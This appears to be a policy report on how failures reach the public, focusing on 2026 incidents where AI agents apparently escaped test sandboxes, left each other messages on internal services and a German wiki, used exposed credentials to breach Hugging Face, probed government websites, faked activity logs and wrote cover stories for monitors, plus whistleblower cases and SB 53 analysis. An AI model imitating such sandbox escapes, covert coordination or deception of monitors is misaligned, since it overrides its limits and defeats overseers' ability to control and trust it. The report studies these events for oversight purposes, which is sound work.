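Zatko was far more senior than Cheung or Shultz, and within about ten weeks his claims had reached three authorities, as well as the Senate and the press. Yet of the three cases, his produced the least clear correction. Inspectors had something definite to examine in Ranbaxy's factories and Theranos's laboratory, while many of Zatko's claims were about how well a company managed its security, which is more open to dispute.

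### The employees who stayed silent

The main criticism of research on known whistleblowers is that it leaves out everyone who knew something and said nothing. This omission could bias the retaliation figures in either direction, as with the cases that Beri and Baker studied. Dyck and colleagues argue that data like theirs understate the harm of speaking, because people speak when they expect the benefits to outweigh the harm. But the data could also overstate it. Nearly 30% of the named employees in their study had a wrongful dismissal suit, which makes a person easier for researchers to find, and some may have gone public because they had already been dismissed.

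The studies of False Claims Act rulings and unemployment benefits avoid this problem by measuring whether more people came forward when conditions changed. They did not need to know who stayed silent, because at least some of the extra complaints must have come from people who would otherwise have said nothing. The survey of Bangladeshi garment workers did something similar by changing how safely workers could answer.

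The estimate of undetected fraud also gives an idea of how rare it is to speak. Suppose that ten employees know about a typical fraud, each decides independently, and there is a 4% chance that at least one of them exposes it. Each person's chance of doing so is then only about 0.4%:

1 − 0.96^(1/10) ≈ 0.4%

A 0.4% chance of disclosure per person is a fifth of the 2% used earlier to illustrate how long a company can keep a secret. At that rate, 50 people who knew about a failure would have only an 18% chance of producing at least one disclosure. The calculation ignores people who told a manager, and it treats accomplices and innocent colleagues alike, although an accomplice has more to lose. Nobody has counted how many employees know about a typical fraud.

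### Conditions at AI companies

Many staff at AI companies see evidence of failures in their ordinary work, which is the first condition for insider disclosure. They may, however, find a failure harder to recognise than a fraud.

Rewards for AI whistleblowers are mostly missing. The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois provide none, and neither does the EU. Copying the SEC's reward programme would not be enough in California. The SEC pays only when penalties exceed $1 million, and California can fine a developer at most $1 million for a single violation, so a single violation would never qualify for a reward.

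Under existing programmes, an employee might qualify for an SEC award by revealing that an AI company had misled investors about a failure, or might use the False Claims Act if the company had defrauded the government over a contract. Both require the company to have broken the relevant law, so they would not cover an honest company with a dangerous model.

Whistleblower protection has improved, but the record of Sarbanes-Oxley is a reason not to expect too much from it, especially for engineers who could lose valuable shares.

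An insider's warning also needs an authority that can check it. The FDA could send inspectors to Ranbaxy's factories, and Theranos's regulator could examine its laboratory. California's AI law creates no comparable inspection service. The European Commission has stronger powers over general-purpose models, but an engineer's claim that a company ignored a danger may be as hard to settle as Zatko's claims about Twitter.

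Outsiders are also less able to find the AI failures that employees don't expose, which could be most of them if employees expose as small a share as they do of frauds. Short sellers, analysts, auditors and industry regulators together exposed about half of the frauds in the table. They could work from published accounts, inspections or the company's books, but few outsiders can see an AI developer's logs.

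## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 came to light

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into or misused other organisations' computer systems. The developers held the fullest records of these incidents, but the agents also left traces on the affected computers and on public websites. Outsiders found some of those traces before the developer had disclosed anything. The incidents are therefore rare evidence of who first notices an AI failure and how long it takes to become public.

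### The Hugging Face breach

In May and June OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. Many of the training environments had no internet access and no way for the agents to communicate with each other. The agents got round both restrictions, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). From 12 May they left messages for each other in a shared internal software service, and from 26 May they used it to reach the internet.

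An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. The next day the security team opened an incident, removed some exposed credentials and began rebuilding the service. The leaders responsible for the response did not know that the agents had built a message board, so OpenAI restarted its tests of how well the models could hack.

By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. Some were stuck on very hard test questions and searched other companies' systems for the answers. On 10 July one of them found login credentials left exposed by users of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Over the next two days the agents got into Hugging Face's own servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

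Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help from OpenAI, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and described an autonomous AI attacker that had carried out more than 17,000 actions, but it did not name OpenAI. Meanwhile, agents were still gaining access to new systems inside OpenAI's network. An automated alert brought the agents to OpenAI's attention on 19 July. Investigators connected them to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, and OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

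OpenAI disclosed its role within a day of discovering it, but by then the breach had been public for five days. Once Hugging Face had announced the breach and begun to investigate, staying silent would have been risky for OpenAI, so nobody can know whether it would have disclosed its role as quickly, or at all, if Hugging Face had missed the attack.

The earlier delay is easier to explain. One team saw warning signs about six weeks before the attack, but the people who decided whether to continue the tests did not learn of them. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded faster to some early signs. It also had not applied its software for monitoring models' written reasoning to these tests. The company estimates that the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

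OpenAI's first disclosure was also incomplete. By the end of July, the company had found that the agents had affected more outside services than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

### The German wiki

Outside researchers discovered the next incident in late August. A group that included Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd was searching the web for unauthorised agent activity when it found DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The group found roughly 17,000 posts by agents under more than 3,700 names, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The first post dated from 24 May. The agents were working on timed web research tasks and used the wiki to share answers and ways around their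 restrictions. A moderator noticed the traffic in June and started deleting pages, and the agents responded by making backups.

The researchers had only indirect evidence that the agents were OpenAI's. About half of the agents chose names that suggested a link to the company, and 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day. The researchers published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed the next day that the agents were its own.

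Different sources claimed that OpenAI's leadership had kept the incident quiet. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of it weeks earlier but did not disclose it while executives were dealing with the Hugging Face breach, according to Geo News' version of the story, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026). Four people said that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the company's investigation. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false.

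The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages and published them, so anyone can check much of their evidence. The claims about OpenAI's leadership, however, depend on anonymous sources. The visits suggest that somebody at OpenAI knew in June, while the sources' mention of "weeks" points to July or August. Both could be right if staff stopped the activity in June and senior officials heard about it later.

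OpenAI said it had treated the wiki as a research matter. It used to regard misalignment, meaning model behaviour that the developer does not want, as something to describe in research publications, and the wiki looked to OpenAI like another example of behaviour it had already documented. The Hugging Face attack breached two companies' security, so OpenAI followed the usual process for security incidents and disclosed it.

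This is a believable account of how staff classified the incident in June. Hospital staff likewise fail to report infections they have come to see as normal. It is less convincing for August, when OpenAI was already investigating agents that had built an unauthorised message board. The wiki also belonged to someone else, and its moderator had been clearing up after the agents.

The Reuters story led to further discoveries. Within hours, an independent German researcher was looking for more sites where agents had gathered, and volunteers kept finding them, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

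### Government websites in Australia and North America

In June, OpenAI's research team asked an agent to look into public spending on medicine. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent tried several ways of getting the information and gained unauthorised access to Australia's Medicare statistics portal. The portal publishes health statistics, and there is no evidence that the agent reached anyone's personal records. OpenAI said it learned of the access in August, while reviewing its models' past behaviour.

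OpenAI told the Australian government about the incident on 10 September in an email to a general mailbox. The message reached the country's cyber security centre five days later, and Anthony Albanese announced the incident on 24 September. He criticised the delay and how OpenAI had sent the notice. The Australian government had not detected the access either.

The next day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways. Huamani and Burke (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, that the agents had taken public information from two SEC sites and from the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no sign that they had entered accounts or seen anything private. It said most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research.

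On the same day, Transluce, an AI research laboratory, announced that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. Its researchers had found the evidence on the open web and shown some of it to OpenAI. OpenAI said its own review had uncovered the activity it disclosed, so it is unclear who found what first.

In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), Cable, Chiu and colleagues also reported a failed attempt on Canada's national library and archives. They worked partly from the records of a Portuguese web archive, through which agents had sent requests. They found no case in which an agent obtained private information, and could not firmly attribute all of the activity to OpenAI.

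### Anthropic, Meta and the outside testers

Anthropic discovered its three break-ins on 24 July, three days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, and disclosed them on 30 July. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its old records. Meta also disclosed that its models had got into outside organisations' systems, according to Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* places Meta's disclosure within days of OpenAI's. Neither account gives the dates of the intrusions or of their discovery.

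On 4 August OpenAI (2026) reported that two external testing partners had also identified incidents in which its models went beyond the limits of a test. The day before it admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had announced that it had paused an unreleased model that escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

### What the dates show

| Incident | Began | When the company knew | First public account | Did a duty to report apply? |
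|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Misuse of internal systems in May; attack from 10 July | One team saw warning signs in late May; OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July | California: no, according to the state; EU: disputed |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | 24 May | Staff probably by 21 June; officials "weeks" before September, according to anonymous sources | Outside researchers and Reuters, 4 September | California: no; EU: unclear |
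| Australian Medicare site (OpenAI) | June | August | Australia's prime minister, 24 September | California: probably not |
| US government websites (mostly attributed to OpenAI) | No date published | During a review that was still under way in September | OpenAI and Transluce, 25 September | California: probably not |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | April | 24 July | Anthropic, 30 July | California: no; EU: disputed |
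| Outside organisations (Meta) | No date in press accounts | No date in press accounts | Meta, soon after OpenAI's July disclosure | California: no |

The public learned of the Hugging Face attack six days after the agents first obtained credentials. Disclosure took 103 days for the German wiki incident, about 98 days for the Medicare access (based on Novaknown's figure of 84 days between the access and OpenAI's email), and at least three months for the earliest Anthropic break-in. Hugging Face differed from the other victims because it recognised an attack and had the staff to investigate it. The wiki's moderator also noticed something wrong and deleted the pages, but this did not reveal whose agents had written them.

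A shorter reporting deadline would have barely shortened most of these delays, because a deadline starts to run only when an incident is discovered. The wiki is the clearest exception. If the visitors on 21 June understood what they saw, the first public account came 75 days after OpenAI's discovery.

None of the six incidents became public through a legally required report. The only American reporting duty in force probably covered none of them, so this is not evidence that reporting duties cannot work. The events people now worry about most can, however, happen without triggering the existing duty.

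Six cases cannot provide a capture rate, and they are an unusual selection. All of them involved someone else's computers or website, where an outsider might find traces. If the agents at OpenAI had only exchanged messages on the company's internal service, the public might never have found out. The table therefore probably omits failures that stay inside a company.

Readers also cannot use the table to rank the companies. OpenAI accounts for most of the rows, but its agents often used names that included the company's, and researchers were looking for them. In July KQED warned that silence from other developers, including Meta, did not mean they had nothing to disclose, and Meta soon made a disclosure of its own. The discoveries were also not independent, because each announcement gave companies and volunteers a reason to look for more incidents.

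### Applying SB 53 to the Hugging Face breach

Arnold and Llerena tested the breach against California's definition of a critical safety incident within days of OpenAI's announcement. They ruled out every category that requires actual harm, which leaves only deception:

1. **Access to a model's weights.** A developer has to report this only if it leads to death or bodily injury, and the breach hurt nobody.
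2. **Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The damage came nowhere near 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion.
3. **Loss of control.** OpenAI's agents did things for days that no human had told them to do. But this category also requires death or bodily injury.
4. **Deception of the developer.** This requires no injury, but the deception must take place outside a test designed to elicit it and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

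The evidence of deception has grown since July. Arnold and Llerena wrote that public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. On 26 August the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had allowed to investigate, published their findings. Mission Local reports that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes it hard to argue that they simply used every available means to finish the task.

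Arnold and Llerena read the law's exclusion for tests more narrowly than KQED, which reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Their reading fits the wording better, because the exclusion covers an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether the agents would deceive the company.

The remaining condition is catastrophic risk, which they considered the hardest to meet. The breach arguably met it, because the definition includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and OpenAI itself called the breach a "warning shot" that showed what such agents can now do. However, the risk must be of an attack on a catastrophic scale. An intrusion that cost little and injured nobody is weak evidence of that, although a regulator who knew how easily the agents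 had escaped might disagree.

The state decided that the breach was not reportable. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that it "did not meet the threshold". The evidence about the faked logs came out 16 days later. Snow's testimony shows how the agency reads the law, but no court has ruled on the question.

SB 53 did not cover the wiki or the intrusions by Anthropic's and Meta's models either, according to Mission Local. The wiki agents may well have met the law's condition about deception, because they had discussed how to hide their behaviour and get round OpenAI's restrictions. But it would be much harder to show that agents exchanging answers to research questions had increased the risk of a catastrophe.

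European law may reach further. The EU's Code of Practice requires reports of serious cybersecurity breaches, and an attack on another company's servers appears to qualify. But Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the AI Act exempts research and that lawyers disagree about whether it applies to models under test. The wiki incident does not clearly fit the Code's categories of security breach or serious harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

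### Is the trigger too narrow?

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the law, telling Mission Local that SB 53 is not intended to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. This is reasonable, because software companies have small security incidents all the time and a state office could not do much with reports of them all. The governor's office added that the state designed the law to be updated as threats changed.

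Arnold and Llerena reply that if companies must report only mass casualties and huge losses, a government learns only what it would find out anyway. They also object that a company must establish how serious an incident is before it knows whether to report it, and that objection fits this case well. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its 15 days ended on 4 August. The outside investigators' evidence of deception came out three weeks later.

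A brief notice in July would have put almost no burden on OpenAI, since it had already published more than California's short report requires. The notice would have mattered more for the wiki, which the company had not made public.

The narrow trigger also makes compliance hard to check. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. When so few events qualify, an office that receives no reports cannot tell whether companies are obeying the law or hiding something.

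Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face breach. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener is not a neutral judge of his own bill, but Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has also called for a broader law. On 3 August, he said AI companies should have to disclose hacks by their agents.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. On 21 August it asked California to strengthen SB 53 by covering frontier models during training and evaluation and requiring developers to monitor them for serious incidents. According to The Next Web, its proposed test is whether conduct "could bypass" another organisation's security controls and expose that organisation's confidential information.

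This test would clearly cover the Hugging Face breach and probably the intrusions by Anthropic's and Meta's models. Because the wording includes "could", the duty would apply even if no data had leaked. The Medicare case is less certain, because the agent reached files that were not public but held nothing sensitive. The wiki would probably fall outside the test, since anyone could edit the site and it held no secrets. So would most of the activity on US government websites. OpenAI's wording would therefore have required a report of the breach it disclosed within a day, but probably not of the episode it took months to disclose.

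The monitoring requirement may be the more valuable part of the proposal. Developers now largely decide for themselves how hard to look for failures, and most of these incidents went unnoticed for weeks. A duty to monitor would start the reporting period sooner because developers would find incidents earlier.

Critics questioned OpenAI's motives. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider suggested that the company could advertise how well its unreleased models hack and then take credit for slowing them down. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, pointed out that some companies now asking for regulation had tried less than a year earlier to overturn most state AI laws. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, mocked parts of OpenAI's statement but welcomed the specific request. OpenAI made the request when California's legislative session was almost over,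 and it was unclear whether lawmakers had time to act.

Arnold and Llerena's wider list includes unexpected behaviour, so it would probably have covered the wiki as well, and regulators could later drop events from it that had become routine. However, if agents often use public websites in unintended ways, a duty to report unexpected behaviour could produce thousands of reports like those about the Census Bureau. Periodic summaries would suit such events better than individual notices.

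Even if California's reporting duty had covered a wide range of incidents, it would not have helped Australia much. The report would have gone to a state office in California, which has no duty to pass it on to the organisation whose system an agent entered. Making sure that organisation was told would require a separate duty to notify victims.

On 16 September, OpenAI published its own rules, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports on behaviour it had seen in the previous six months. The framework covers behaviour that SB 53 does not, but it is voluntary, so OpenAI decides what to include and can change its mind.

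### The official inquiries

On 4 August, soon after OpenAI's announcement, a group of State Attorneys General (2026) wrote that the company might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, and asked it to preserve all evidence about the Hugging Face intrusion. The request matters because OpenAI held the most complete records of what its agents had done. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation by early September.

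US Senator Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI for a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and done something unauthorised. Blumenthal (2026) also asked when the company first knew that agents were using outside sites, and why it had not disclosed this. He gave OpenAI until 24 September to reply. A senator's letter does not compel an answer, and Mission Local reported that earlier requests from members of Congress for key records had achieved little. Fortune reported that Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety bill, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. He suggested that this might show the need for mandatory rules.

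Australia ordered an urgent review of how it responds to cyber incidents caused by AI. Albanese said the government would take advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to involve the federal police. The review's findings will also inform a planned law on AI standards.

The European Commission can demand answers, and it has gone furthest towards using that power on both OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed on 14 October that the Commission's AI Office had sent the companies requests for information. The office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Among other things, it wanted to know whether the agents had affected any EU-based organisation.

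*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting that the Commission was preparing formal investigations by early December. The exemption for research is likely to be the main legal obstacle. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research, a breach that could lead to a fine. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. It could open proceedings in December, or the decision could be delayed until January.

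## What insiders at AI companies have disclosed and what happened to them

Insiders did little to expose the agent incidents of 2026, apart from the anonymous sources who told Reuters what OpenAI's officials had known about the German wiki. But staff at AI companies have spoken out many times since 2024. Some revealed specific facts that outsiders could check, some gave general warnings, and some were mainly arguing with their employer about whether they could speak.

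### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. A confidentiality agreement, by contrast, forbids people to reveal inside information but lets them criticise their employer.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked in OpenAI's governance division, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company when he left in 2024. This put nearly $2 million at risk, about 85% of his family's net worth, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI exodus* (2024). Vox reported on the agreements that May, and OpenAI soon promised to release former employees from them, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI*. OpenAI probably acted quickly because journalists could read the agreements themselves.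 Kokotajlo could then criticise OpenAI, but a confidentiality agreement still prevented him from describing much of what he had seen there.

In July 2024 insiders complained to the SEC that OpenAI's restrictive agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. The SEC forbids companies from obstructing people who want to contact it. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to bar such disclosures. That October it became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, though the publication Transformer found the policy vague about what protection employees would get. Its reporting channels also run through OpenAI's legal team, which would have to defend the company if an employee sued. The insiders stayed anonymous, so it is unknown whether complaining harmed them.

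### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, thirteen people signed an open letter to AI companies in general. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported that they wanted protection from retaliation and complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies. *The Open Letter*, from CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, criticised the signatories for writing about paperwork instead of describing the dangers.

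Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, made a single specific allegation to The New York Times. He said some OpenAI employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported Microsoft's denial and suggested that the agreements might explain why the charges seemed so thin.

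Microsoft then reversed its denial and told the Times that Bing had tried out an early version of the model in India before Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board had reviewed the tests. Kokotajlo had therefore revealed a real hidden failure, but more than a year late, when little was left to correct.

OpenAI responded to the letter that it was proud of its safety record. Jacob Hilton, who signed openly, credited OpenAI for dropping the ban on criticism, but wrote that employees might still fear "being fired and sued for damages".

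### Meta's chatbot rules and the warnings about monitoring

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages. The rules allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called these passages errors and removed them after Reuters asked about them. US Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation. Reuters did not say who supplied the document, and the source is not known to have suffered any consequences.

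A parent could have found a disturbing conversation, but only an internal document could show that Meta's staff had approved such conversations in advance. The source had good reason to stay anonymous, because Meta had used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, from promoting her memoir about the company.

Months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees also warned OpenAI's executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, takes this account from a letter by members of Congress that cited The New York Times.

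OpenAI has since admitted that it had not applied its monitoring software to those tests, which supports the substance of the warning. The newspaper is still the only source for the executives' reply. OpenAI did not mention the warnings in its 31 August response to an earlier letter from Congress.

The two employees warned of a gap that the company could have closed before the breach, but they told only people who were responsible for shipping a product. The company added new monitors only afterward. It is not known whether the employees suffered for speaking up.

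### Dismissals in 2024 and January 2026

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK reported that it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner had earlier sent the board his memo about weak security, and he said this was partly why he was dismissed. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024) relays his account but cautions that it is only one side of the story.

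Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a safety planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. The memo is not known to have led to any correction.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected inside the company to its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT and had raised concerns about children. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague and denied any connection with her objections. She called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Her dismissal made the case public, but the plan was already known, so she revealed no hidden failure.

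Sayidali and colleagues point out that hardly anyone in her position could prove retaliation. Timing does not settle it. Suppose 400 employees of a large company voice safety concerns in a year, and the company dismisses 5% of its staff each year for unrelated reasons. About three of the 400 would then lose their jobs within eight weeks of speaking, purely by coincidence:

400 × 5% × 8/52 ≈ 3

Neither outsiders nor colleagues can tell those three from a fourth person whom the company dismissed for speaking, and colleagues may keep quiet in either case.

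### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation and was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models' written reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

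OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Sources told the Journal that the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face breach (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

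OpenAI gave its fullest public answer on 9 October, after the researchers had published their account. It said a thorough investigation had found that they broke clear policies on sensitive information. It also referred to a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", according to The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid 'suspicious' exit claims* (2026). In the same statement, OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", a line also quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI added that it encourages critical debate about safety and does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

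Korbak, Wang and Balesni had given their side on 8 October in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they did not believe they had ever exceeded their job mandates in dealing with outsiders. They said the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still writing its policies during the work. According to the letter, Korbak had tried to follow the policies in place at the time, and Balesni had discussed his work with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

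Wang's case was different. OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it. The department did not, and she accidentally opened a sensitive message. She wrote that she told the executive within minutes.

All three denied leaking information for a 1 September article in The Information about a technique that made OpenAI's Astra model harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their own work. They had heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but said nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them.

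Korbak's and OpenAI's accounts conflict less than they seem to. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him because of "the way" he communicated with METR. The company could have accepted that he had to talk to METR and still objected to what he sent or how he sent it. Balesni's account is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's. He says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", which sounds like an objection to the contact itself.

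How they communicated may matter too. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, that had disappearing messages turned on. Many people use that setting for ordinary privacy, but it also prevents an employer from checking what its staff have shared, and in August state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve all evidence about the breach. Redwood had taken part in the investigation with OpenAI's permission, so contact with Greenblatt was not improper in itself. The chats' contents are not public.

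In its October statements, OpenAI did not identify any document the researchers had shared, anyone who had received it or any rule they had broken. An employer may have legal reasons to say little about former staff, so this does not show that OpenAI had no evidence. The researchers cannot prove their account either. Their letter describes what they were asked to do and what they believed, but reproduces no messages. They deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Nobody has shown publicly that OpenAI punished them for their views on safety, or that they broke its rules.

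### Would the law protect these contacts?

Existing law probably would not protect the researchers' contacts with METR or Redwood, because both are private organisations. California's SB 53 and section 1102.5 mainly protect disclosures to officials or people inside the company. Section 1102.5 applies even when disclosure is part of someone's job, which would help Korbak if METR were a permitted recipient. The main federal bill would likewise protect disclosures to regulators, Congress and people inside the company, but not to a private evaluator.

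The researchers might have a better legal claim based on what they said inside OpenAI. As safety staff, they were probably covered employees under SB 53. If Balesni warned executives that unreadable reasoning created a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, the Act may protect that warning. OpenAI could still try to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway, and an obvious argument would be that he had seriously breached its information policy.

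An employee can thus be safer telling the attorney general about a danger than discussing it with the specialists the company has invited to investigate, even though the specialists are more likely to understand the evidence.

### What followed the dismissals

Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Karl Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed researchers for doing so. Two days before the dismissals became public, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord that committed AI companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The three critics help AI whistleblowers speak out, so they are not neutral. Their argument also depends on what the researchers shared, because a company can work with outside auditors and still restrict what they see.

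On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. They set a deadline of 13 November.

OpenAI kept working with METR after dismissing the researchers, who had feared it would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop. In mid-November the company announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors in "Our first phase of embedded assessments". The researchers had also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups. Without such rules, staff can't tell which conversations might get them fired, and cautious employees will probably talk to these groups less.

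### Warnings from many employees at once

Several senior people made public statements when they left AI companies in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a resignation letter warning that "the world is in peril", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). An OpenAI researcher resigned over advertising in ChatGPT and wrote in The New York Times that the adverts could be used to manipulate users. Both left voluntarily, and their warnings were more about where the companies were heading than about something that had already happened.

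The largest collective warning came on 28 July, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI. A company could hardly single out one person for signing when so many others had signed too.

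The companies' leaders responded sympathetically. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later praised a proposal for industry-wide limits. The letter may have made it easier for them to take these positions, but they also had their own reasons, including the summer's incidents. The letter asked for a policy and did not disclose a particular failure.

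On 24 November Axios published a more alarming account, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). It cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies, who said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. According to the sources, these models were hard or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning entirely, while others wrote a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff disagreed about whether to keep future models inside the companies or to stop training new ones.

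OpenAI told Axios it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Anthropic had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The sources were anonymous, and Mills does not describe any retaliation or any change that resulted from their disclosures.

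More than two dozen sources are much harder to dismiss than one disgruntled employee, but some of them worked outside the companies, and colleagues who attend the same meetings may be repeating the same information. Some of their claims also match public evidence. For example, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra says the model is harder to monitor, and unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack. But the article does not say which models produced cover stories, in which tests or how often, so an investigator would have to begin by asking the companies.

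### How much outsiders could check

| Episode | Specific safety failure revealed | Could outsiders check it? | Known personal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | None, but showed limits on speech | Yes, from the documents | Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million |
| Right to Warn letter, June 2024 | GPT-4 tests in India without prior review | Yes, Microsoft confirmed it | None known |
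| OpenAI's 2023 forum breach, published July 2024 | Theft of technical details | Little beyond the sources' word | None known |
| OpenAI's shorter safety tests, April 2025 | Testing cut from months to days | Little beyond the sources' word | None known |
| Meta's chatbot rules, August 2025 | Rules that allowed sensual chats with children | Yes, Meta confirmed them | None known |
| OpenAI safety executive, January 2026 | None | Does not apply | Dismissal, cause disputed |
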